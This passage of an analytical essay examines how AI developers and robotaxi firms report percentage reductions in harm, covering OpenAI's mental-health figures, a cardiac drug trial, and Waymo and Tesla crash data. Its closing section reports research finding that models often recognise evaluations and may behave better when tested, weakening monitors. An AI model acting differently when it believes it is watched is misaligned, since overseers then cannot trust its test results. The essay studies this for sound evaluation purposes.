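OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The corresponding shares of messages were 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.03%. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the 0.15% share still held then, about 1.35 million people a week were having conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent.

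These figures count users in trouble, while the 65% is a fall in bad responses, so calculating an absolute reduction also requires knowing how often the August model responded badly to those users. About 500 of every million messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. If the August model responded badly to 10% of those, a 65% reduction prevents about 33 bad responses per million messages, compared with about 3 if it responded badly to 1%. The automated test doesn't provide this rate, because its 23% comes from conversations selected to cause failures.

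The prevalence figures are also uncertain. OpenAI explains that it has to tolerate false alarms for its detection system to catch enough real cases. If 1 message in 10,000 is a real case, a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages will produce about as many false alarms as there are real cases.

OpenAI has since published the kind of absolute rate that is missing here, but for harassment. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of turns, or 1 in 1,800, would potentially violate OpenAI's harassment policy before other safeguards acted. To make the estimate, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the final response in conversations broadly representative of real use. It calls the method experimental and says that some estimates are significantly biased. Even so, comparable self-harm estimates for both models would have allowed readers to convert the 65% into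 an absolute reduction.

### What OpenAI has measured since

GPT-5.1 Instant, the successor released in November 2025, did worse than the October model on two of the tests above. The failure rate rose from 5.6% to 11.7% for mental health and from 1.4% to 5.5% for emotional reliance. OpenAI called both a slight regression, which is fair in percentage points. But in October OpenAI had reported relative changes in failures, and by that measure bad responses doubled in the first test and nearly quadrupled in the second. Early live measurements suggested a slight improvement for mental health and a regression for emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI noted that these measurements have wide error bars because bad responses are so rare, but it had given no error bars for its live figures in October.

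Test results in the same document complicate the decision to send distressed users to a reasoning model. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, failed 4% of the self-harm intent test, compared with 11% for the October version of GPT-5 Instant. On the mental health test, which covers delusions, psychosis and mania, it failed 53%, compared with 6% for Instant. OpenAI had just trained Instant on mental health, and the test is deliberately hard, so the gap in ordinary use is surely smaller. But a developer that calls one of these two modes safer has to say which harm it means.

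In May 2026, OpenAI switched to counting good responses. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe-response performance in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others, but it didn't give the starting rates. If these are relative increases, the 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60%, which cuts bad responses by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which cuts them by three quarters. The old model also can't have given safe responses in more than two thirds of suicide and self-harm cases, because the new rate would then exceed 100%.

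OpenAI also began testing with simulated users, whose messages change in reply to the model's. This is more realistic than a fixed script, but the results vary just as much. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on self-harm, with 8.7% of responses breaking policy against 7.6%. By August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gave 16.1% for GPT-5.5 Instant and 18.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant. Both rates had roughly doubled, and GPT-5.3 Instant now did worse. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across its system cards, because its policies, graders and test data keep changing.

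The August card also reports conflicting results from a test and from live use. In the simulated self-harm conversations, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses broke policy, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced, a statistically significant increase. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its live experiments, and said it would investigate the disparity. The simulated users may probe a weakness that real users seldom reach, or the live experiments may have been too small to detect a real change in something so rare. A developer in this position shouldn't claim either that the rate tripled or that it didn't change.

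OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra, the company's most capable model, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. It found no statistically significant differences between the other two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and their predecessors. Most people got one of those two models. ChatGPT gave Sol to paying users and Luna to free users in October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. GPT-6.2 Sol is already replacing GPT-6 Sol for paying users, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reports that GPT-5.6 will retire on 23 December. Because the tests are changing as fast as the models, the published scores don't show how today's ChatGPT compares with the one in the October 2025 claim.

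OpenAI has also broadened what it tests. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) presents an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed experts and says that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that just over half of the benchmark's 1,215 synthetic conversations are not acute, and that the grader is an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark gives a fuller picture of how well a model answers, but it doesn't measure what happens to people after a conversation ends.

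### When the proxy improved and patients died

Medicine has a famous example of what can go wrong. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these extra beats, and by the late 1980s doctors were prescribing them to heart attack survivors in the reasonable hope of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs prevented deaths.

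The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient. For the main comparison, they used patients whose extra beats had fallen by at least 80%, so the proxy had already improved in all of them. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had reduced their extra beats or to a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is a relative risk of 2.4 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.7), or one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. Deaths from irregular heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, occurred in 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

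A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial longer. The investigators stopped testing it too, after 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in the first two weeks of treatment, compared with 3 of 660 who did not get the drug.

An advertisement promising "80% fewer irregular heartbeats" would have been true of these patients. People with the extra beats were at risk, but suppressing the beats didn't remove that risk, and the most likely explanation for the deaths is that the drugs could trigger fatal rhythms themselves. Researchers needed a placebo group and a count of deaths to discover this, because counting extra beats could never have revealed it.

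Other proxies are more reliable. Blood pressure is a proxy for stroke, and trials that counted strokes have repeatedly shown that lowering blood pressure reduces them. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for when a proxy can replace the real outcome. Roughly, the treatment must affect the outcome only through the proxy. Blood pressure comes much closer to meeting that test than extra heartbeats did.

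### What would validate an AI proxy

Some AI proxies are easy to validate because the measured behavior is nearly the same as the harm. If an agent deletes the only copy of a folder, for example, the deletion is itself the harm. In mental health, a response does harm through what a person thinks and does over the following days, and a safer model can affect that in ways the count of bad responses doesn't capture. Someone who gets a crisis number every time they mention despair may stop mentioning it. The chatbot would then give fewer bad responses because the person was telling it less, even though they were no better off. A cold, useless answer can also comply fully with policy, and thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, a review of one of OpenAI's system cards, makes the related complaint that such measures check only for policy violations.

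The October update probably reduced harm, because a chatbot that stops giving out self-harm instructions has a far more obvious way to prevent harm than a pill that makes a heart tracing look more normal. The size of the reduction is unknown. A 65% fall in bad responses could accompany a 50% fall in injuries or a 2% fall.

To find out, OpenAI could release an update to a random half of users first, and ask volunteers from both halves to fill in standard questionnaires on distress and suicidal thoughts before the release and some weeks after it. It would need to follow up people who had stopped using ChatGPT, since they may be the ones it didn't help. A single trial would show whether that update helped, but it would take a series of trials, over several updates, to show whether larger falls in bad responses reliably go with larger falls in harm. A developer needs to know this before it can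 convert a percentage fall in bad responses into a percentage fall in harm.

*Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) argues that test scores should be calibrated against clinically meaningful anchors, including the performance of human experts. It also shows how an average can hide important cases. Among 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench, an OpenAI test of medical answers, 26.8% concerned postpartum depression, 4.5% concerned suicidal crisis, and 0.9% (three conversations) concerned psychosis.

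Researchers have begun to measure what happens to users, but their studies don't validate OpenAI's proxy. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and dependence and less socialising, but people chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 210 adults either a purpose-built therapy chatbot or a place on a waiting list, and symptoms of depression and anxiety improved more in the chatbot group. That trial shows that developers can measure health outcomes within weeks, but because it compared a chatbot with no chatbot,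 it doesn't show what happens when a chatbot gives fewer bad responses.

Developers still have good reasons to rely on proxies such as bad responses. The worst outcomes are rare. If 10 in 100,000 users die by suicide in a year, roughly the world average, a trial would need about 15 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but OpenAI would have to match their accounts to death records, which few users would want. Outcomes are also slow to appear, and by the time a year-long trial ends, the developer will have retired the model being tested. Bad responses turn up within days, and OpenAI can use them to retrain the model before anyone has proved that they injure people. A company that finds its chatbot encouraging a delusion should fix the chatbot without waiting for a trial.

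All of that justifies using the proxy to guide fixes, but not telling users that they are 65–80% less likely to come to harm. OpenAI didn't make that claim; its headline refers to responses that fall short of desired behaviour. Many readers will infer it anyway. The company could have avoided this by adding that it doesn't know how much harm the better responses prevented.

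## Measuring use and the baseline: self-driving cars

OpenAI could count bad responses but not the people they hurt. Researchers who study self-driving cars can count injuries because companies and the police record them. To turn those counts into a percentage, they also need the exposure (miles driven) and the rate at which human drivers crash on comparable roads. AI developers publish no equivalent record of use for general-purpose systems, so self-driving cars are a better example of what a sound percentage requires.

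Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports on its safety hub that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It says they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

### Three crashes against 58

The hub also gives the absolute difference, which is 55 fewer crashes. If that is a 94.8% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes, and Waymo's cars had about 3. The rates for individual cities also imply three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, with none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

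A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 (95% confidence interval, assuming crashes happen independently). Compared with 58, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%. One more serious crash would have lowered the headline figure from 95% to 93%. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports, and when it can't get a report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" for this outcome. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%.

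In Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, the hub shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes. Human drivers would have had about 10 over Waymo's miles in Los Angeles, so having none is impressive. In Atlanta they would have had only about 1.9, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

The absolute benefit is about one serious crash avoided for every 4.9 million miles, or about one every 4,900 years for someone who rides 1,000 miles a year.

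### Where the 58 comes from

The interval above covers only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. It doesn't cover possible error in the comparison figure of 58 crashes, which Waymo calculated from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven, after several adjustments.

A comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers has to count the same kinds of crash for both. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021, and for most of that time the order covered even trivial contact. The human baseline comes from police records, which generally miss such minor crashes because people don't report them. Waymo therefore uses outcomes that appear in both sets of records, such as an injury or a deployed airbag. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched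 its car, because police data wouldn't list that car as a crashed vehicle.

Waymo also has to count vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. If a company divided its own crashed vehicles by its miles, but the nation's crashes by the nation's miles, a fleet exactly as safe as average would appear to crash 78% more often.

Road type also matters, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than surface streets. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of surface streets Waymo's cars use, so the 95% figure doesn't apply to freeways.

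Even within one county, a dense centre has more crashes per mile than a quiet suburb. Waymo divides each area into small map cells and weights each cell's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs. If they do a tenth of their driving downtown, their average is 1.5. A robotaxi company that does half its driving downtown should compare its crash rate with 3.5.

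The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes don't reach the police, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo applies this correction only to crashes with any reported injury, so the 95% figure for serious injuries doesn't depend on it. In the corrected category, Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes against an expected 1,024, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the reduction would be 74%. The correction is reasonable, since Waymo reports minor injuries that other drivers might not. But it relies on a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

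Some differences remain between Waymo's driving and the human benchmark. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust the benchmark for time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and people in old cars, so a robotaxi may be less of an improvement over a sober professional in a new car. Waymo says no public data would let it compare its cars with taxis or human ride-hailing drivers across these outcomes.

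A study of insurance claims, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, covered 25 million driverless miles. It found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than for people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. If that result is right, the age of other people's cars explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

### The RAVE checklist

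These choices give a company plenty of room to pick a flattering method, which is one reason researchers wrote the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist. It sets out good practice for studies that compare the crash records of automated vehicles with those of human drivers. Its lead author, John Scanlon, is a safety researcher at Waymo, so the company helped write the standard people use to judge its claims, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

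*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) summarises the checklist's central demand that crash outcomes and exposure measures should match, with allowance for geography, road type, operating conditions and the circumstances in which the system is designed to drive. A company can't, for example, count only crashes on city streets but include miles driven everywhere. Under the checklist, researchers should also reconcile the different reporting rules for companies and people. Waymo published an item-by-item assessment of its method against the checklist in 2025, so critics can object to particular choices.

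The checklist recommends reporting crashes per mile, because miles per crash distorts comparisons. In its example, one system goes from 750,000 to 1 million miles between crashes, and another from 250,000 to 500,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, but the first has cut its crash rate by 25% and the second by 50%. Multiples of distance can also mislead. A car that goes ten times as far between crashes sounds far better than one that goes seven times as far, but the reductions in crash rate are 90% and 86%.

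### An independent count

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The paper uses crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. The paper then excludes incidents that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or occurred while a person was driving, along with two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, leaving 736 incidents.

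Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding to the human total, while Teoh and his colleagues removed minor crashes from the companies' total. They read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and didn't belong to a well-known company. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, or 22%.

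Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways. The reduction is 68% (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

The result depends heavily on the judgement about what people would report. Counting all 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars would have made them appear to crash 83% more often than people. By contrast, leaving out the 39 "maybe" cases among the 64 incidents counted would have raised the reduction from 68% to 88%. The authors included those cases to be conservative. Their judgements were subjective but not arbitrary, since they found signs of police involvement in the reports for 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

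Results varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher according to the study, and 4% higher according to the study's press release, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

The Austin estimate is based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. The data are consistent with anything from an 87% reduction to nearly four times the human rate, and one fewer crash would have changed the estimate to a 48% reduction. The estimate is therefore not evidence that the cars are worse than human drivers in Austin. Waymo had driven 21 million miles there by June 2026, and reports 84% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers.

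The institute also complained that companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, but not how far their cars drive. Only Waymo publishes enough about its mileage to calculate a rate. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 41 crashes that the researchers judged possibly reportable, but without its mileage nobody can tell whether that is many or few. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types. This approach can cover every company that files reports, and might show that one has an unusual share of crashes at intersections, but it can't show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers.

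Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage reports broken down by month, location and whether a person was supervising. They also warn that reading crash descriptions one by one will become impractical as fleets grow.

### How 68% and 95% can both be right

The two figures count different harms, because most police-reported crashes injure nobody, while the 95% refers only to crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The table lists the main results in order of severity. The intervals for Waymo's figures use the approximate counts recovered from the hub.

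| Counted by | Harm | Waymo crashes | Miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Crash a person would probably or possibly report | 64 | 50 million | 68% (60% to 75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | Reportable crash with a known injury | 14 | 50 million | 81% (68% to 89%) |
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 183 | 271 million | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 271 million | 82% (77% to 85%) |
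| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 3 | 271 million | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The reduction grows with severity, which may be because a careful driver can avoid running into other cars but has less control over being hit from behind. Being hit from behind at a red light often causes neck injuries but is seldom fatal. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, a reduction that could be due to chance. Waymo's data show a similar pattern. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while front-to-rear injury crashes fell by 48% and made up almost half of those that remained.

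An earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles also found larger reductions for more serious crashes, within a single dataset. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Waymo's cars had police-reported crashes 55% less often than human drivers, and crashes with any injury 80% less often.

The benchmarks differ too, especially in San Francisco. Without the 32% correction, Waymo's benchmark for Phoenix is about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, the same as the institute's. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is about 4.6 and the institute's is 1.27. The most likely reason is that the institute averaged over the whole urban area around the bay, while Waymo gave extra weight to the crowded streets where its cars spend most of their time. The benchmarks also cover different years. If Waymo's weighting is sound, the institute's 35% for San Francisco is probably too low.

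This matters for the overall figures because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. If Waymo's benchmarks for the city were 3.6 times too high, the full size of the disagreement, the expected number of serious crashes would fall from 58 to about 35, and the reduction from 95% to 91%. Even a large error in the benchmark changes this result little, because only three serious crashes were observed. The reduction in crashes with any injury depends more on the adjustments to the benchmark. Using the institute's rate for San Francisco and dropping the 32% correction for unreported injuries would lower it from 82% to about 57%. Neither change seems justified, since the cars do drive in the dense parts of the city and people do leave injuries unreported.

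### Miles with nobody in the car

All these rates are per vehicle mile, but passengers care about the risk per trip. A robotaxi also drives to pick people up and to recharge, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's count were empty when they crashed. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, each passenger mile would require two vehicle miles. Compared with people driving themselves, the 68% reduction would then become 36%, and the 95% reduction would become 90%. Human taxis drive empty miles too, so the adjustment would be smaller for passengers who would otherwise have taken one.

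Empty cars also lower the injury rate directly, because there are fewer people to hurt. Waymo argues that this can't explain most of the benefit, since an airbag in its cars deploys whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence for the vehicle-mile figure, but it doesn't show the benefit per passenger mile.

Waymo is less convincing when it argues that robotaxis would have to increase overall driving by more than 80% before the added traffic increased total harm. That threshold is wrong, because if cars with 80% fewer crashes per mile replaced all human driving, total mileage would have to grow fivefold before crashes exceeded their old level. But if a robotaxi ride replaces a walk or a train journey, almost all of the ride's crash risk may be additional. To tell whether total harm would rise, we need to know which trips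 people would otherwise have taken, as well as the reduction per mile.

### Tesla and the average American car

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Owners can switch it on and off, so it resembles an AI product's optional mode more closely than a robotaxi does. Tesla's safety claims about FSD are much like Waymo's. According to Reuters (2026), Tesla's finance chief said in July 2025 that a car using FSD was ten times safer, and in November Elon Musk showed shareholders a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". By 2026, Electrek reports, Tesla's safety page listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, which makes the rate with FSD 88% lower.

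Tesla counts different crashes for its own cars than for the US average. For its own cars, it counts a major collision when an airbag or a similar one-time restraint deploys. For the US average, it uses a federal survey of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away, and counts every vehicle involved. A car with a dented door therefore counts as a "major collision" if the other car was towed. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the resulting US count as nearly 5 million major collisions. That is almost half the number of vehicles in all the crashes that police recorded in 2022, which was 10.5 million.

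The federal survey records airbag deployments, so Tesla could have compared airbag crashes in both groups. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, did this for Reuters, using the data behind the earlier claim of ten times. He found that Teslas using driver assistance went about three times as far between airbag crashes as the average vehicle. This lowers the estimated reduction in crashes per mile from 90% to about 67%, before correcting any other problems with the comparison.

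The cars also differ in age. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, according to Reuters. Newer cars from most manufacturers brake automatically in an emergency and warn of vehicles in the blind spot, whether or not they can drive themselves. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that an owner deciding whether to switch FSD on needs a comparison with the same car with FSD off. In Tesla's figures for November 2025, cars with FSD on went 8.9 million highway miles between major collisions, and manually driven Teslas with active safety features went 5 million. The cars with FSD on went 1.8 times as far, which means 44% fewer major collisions per mile. Comparing them with the US average of 1.5 million miles implies 83% fewer.

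Koopman doesn't trust even the 44% figure. Owners who pay for FSD may be older or live in areas with better roads. They may use it on easy stretches and take over in heavy traffic, and FSD can reportedly shut off in sun glare, which also endangers human drivers. As in Anthropic's session data, users' choice of mode could bias the comparison.

Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting window is 30 seconds. A longer window would include more crashes in which FSD created a dangerous situation and the driver failed to recover from it, but also more that were purely the driver's fault. Tesla could publish both counts. Koopman adds that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that transmits the data. Losing this data makes Teslas look better against the US average, but the effect should partly cancel out when comparing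 Teslas with FSD on and off.

In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised these objections in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The letter relies heavily on Reuters and Koopman, so it isn't a third independent analysis. It does explain that NHTSA couldn't settle the dispute from its own crash reports because they don't include miles travelled or the number of vehicles in use. The senators asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's claims, and urged it to collect mileage, road type and operating conditions, along with the data behind any public claim about safety.

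Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that Tesla also presented its self-published statistics to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, who decide whether to allow the system.

### Tesla's defence and its newer method

Tesla defends the tow-away survey as the closest federal match to its own definition of a major collision. The main alternative covers all police-reported crashes, of which about 72% involve only property damage. Tesla also notes that official data miss unreported crashes, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. Both points are fair, but neither explains why Tesla didn't use the airbag records in the survey it chose.

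Tesla had no suitable federal breakdown of highway and non-highway collision rates, so it split the national rate in the proportions seen among its own manually driven cars. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions in a similar way. These "US averages" therefore partly reflect data from Tesla drivers.

Tesla's better defence is that the US average is secondary, and that the most direct comparison is between Teslas with FSD on and Teslas driven manually, because the data for both come from the same fleet and recording system. Tesla makes that comparison with actual counts in its *Article 39* dashboard, which it prepared to support European approval. The table shows major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. The manually driven cars all had active safety features.

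| Road type | Major collisions with FSD | Miles with FSD | Rate per million miles: FSD, manual | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 1,206 million | 0.118, 0.213 | 45% (34% to 54%) |
| Arterial | 29 | 201 million | 0.144, 0.459 | 69% (55% to 78%) |
| Urban collector | 162 | 423 million | 0.383, 0.760 | 50% (41% to 57%) |
| Local access | 49 | 82 million | 0.597, 0.999 | 40% (21% to 55%) |

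This is a great improvement. It measures the same outcome for FSD and manual driving, includes the intervals, and lets readers do calculations that Tesla didn't. Across all roads, there were 382 collisions in 1,912 million miles with FSD, a rate 61% lower than in manual driving. But 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. If manual drivers had divided their miles among road types as FSD drivers did, the reduction would be 49%, so the mix of roads accounts for the other 12 percentage points.

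Even the 49% may be too high. Tesla says it can't match the two groups for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and describes the results as associations, not causal estimates. It also limits the FSD group to cars with its newer Hardware 4 computer but describes no such limit for the manual group, so the cars using FSD may still be newer on average.

These differences could explain the whole 49% only if manual miles were about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same type of road. That gap would be large but not absurd, since the choice of streets in San Francisco appears to change the human injury rate by more than a factor of three. FSD with an attentive driver may well be safer than manual driving, but the data don't establish by how much. Tesla could find out with a randomised trial that gives a free month of FSD to half of a group of willing owners and compares all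 the miles each half drives, with the system on or off.

Early European results don't come from such a trial either, and they include far fewer crashes. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 12 collisions in 102.1 million kilometres with FSD, and 627 in 1,295.7 million kilometres of manual driving in Teslas with active safety features. Tesla presents this as 4.1 times fewer collisions per kilometre, a 76% reduction. Matching for highway and non-highway driving lowers the reduction to 70%, and with only 12 collisions, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. In July, after 65 million kilometres, Tesla had reported 5.2 times fewer.

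None of these comparisons shows how FSD would perform without supervision, because they measure the software and a human driver together, and the driver prevented some crashes. Waymo's figures, by contrast, are for cars with nobody at the wheel, although remote staff can advise the software when it gets stuck.

### What an outsider can check

Waymo lets anyone download its miles by city, the outcome of each crash it counted and the data behind its geographical weighting. Each crash is listed with its federal report number, so a sceptic can look it up and recalculate the percentage if they think Waymo put it in the wrong category. The institute combined Waymo's mileage with its own reading of the crash reports and still found a large reduction.

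Outsiders have to trust Waymo's own mileage figures, but a modest error wouldn't change the result much. If Waymo had overstated its driverless miles by 10%, the institute's 68% would fall to 65%.

Tesla now publishes crash counts and miles, but outsiders can't trace the counts to individual crashes. Koopman and the senators say that Tesla redacts details in its federal reports that other companies leave public. Police records are little help because they don't show whether automation was running (*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, 2023). Researchers therefore have to rely on the rates Tesla chooses to release.

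The Dutch vehicle authority has seen more of Tesla's data than the public has. Tesla says the two spent several months auditing the collision data, removing duplicates and checking whether FSD was on. The audit makes simple counting errors less likely, but information about weather and traffic is still missing. Tesla could publish the federal report numbers for the 382 FSD collisions, where they exist, and stop redacting the descriptions. Researchers could then read what happened in those crashes and judge whether five seconds was long enough.

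## From test results to real use, and the records that are missing

Waymo counts crashes on real streets. For most AI products, the percentage reduction in harm that a developer can report comes from a test, because the developer wants to know how a mode behaves before millions of people use it, and because nobody keeps a full record of what goes wrong afterwards. That percentage holds in real use only if the safer mode removes the same share of harm there as it did in the test.

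### Why the percentage can change outside the test

The percentage by which a safeguard reduces harm can vary widely with the mix of careless mistakes and attacks. Suppose an action check stops 90% of an agent's careless deletions but only 20% of the damage from prompt injection. If careless deletions cause 80% of the harm in the developer's test, the check cuts total harm by 76%. At a company under constant attack, injections might cause 80% of the harm, and the same check would cut it by 34%. To work out the 34%, a customer who has only the 76% would need the reduction for each kind of harm and an estimate of their own mix.

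Tests built from hard cases can even get the direction of change wrong. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked how well one such set of tests, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", had predicted real use. For types of banned content whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a new release, the tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. That figure could come from as few as 13 comparisons, so it is rough. Still, a developer whose only evidence is "60% fewer failures on our hardest prompts" should be cautious about promising that users will see any reduction in failures.

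Small changes in wording can also affect how often a model gives a harmful answer. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI paraphrase 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the models. They estimated that Phi-4, a small open model, would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia less than once in a million tries, but would do so 19% of the time for one of its paraphrases.

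The number of answers per question can also change which model looks safer. When the researchers took only each model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of 313 questions harmfully. After 10,000 answers to each question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions, and Qwen to 64%.

A percentage can go out of date even without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. They couldn't tell how much of this variation came from changes in use and how much came from OpenAI's adjustments, such as edits to the model's standing instructions.

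### Systems that recognise a test

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published evidence that advanced models are getting harder to oversee. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses monitors, which are usually AI models that review another model's actions and written reasoning. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

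A model that considers whether it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where it does. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour. Developers need that information to support a comparative claim. The true share may also be higher, since Anthropic allows in its 2026 Risk Report that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

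If models behave better when they recognise a test, a model that recognises more tests will look safer than it is. Suppose two models both misbehave in 4% of real sessions and of tests they don't recognise, but in only 1% of tests they do recognise. If the older model recognises 20% of tests and the newer one 90%, they will misbehave in 3.4% and 1.3% of test sessions. The developer could then report a 62% reduction in misbehaviour, although the two models misbehave equally often in real use.

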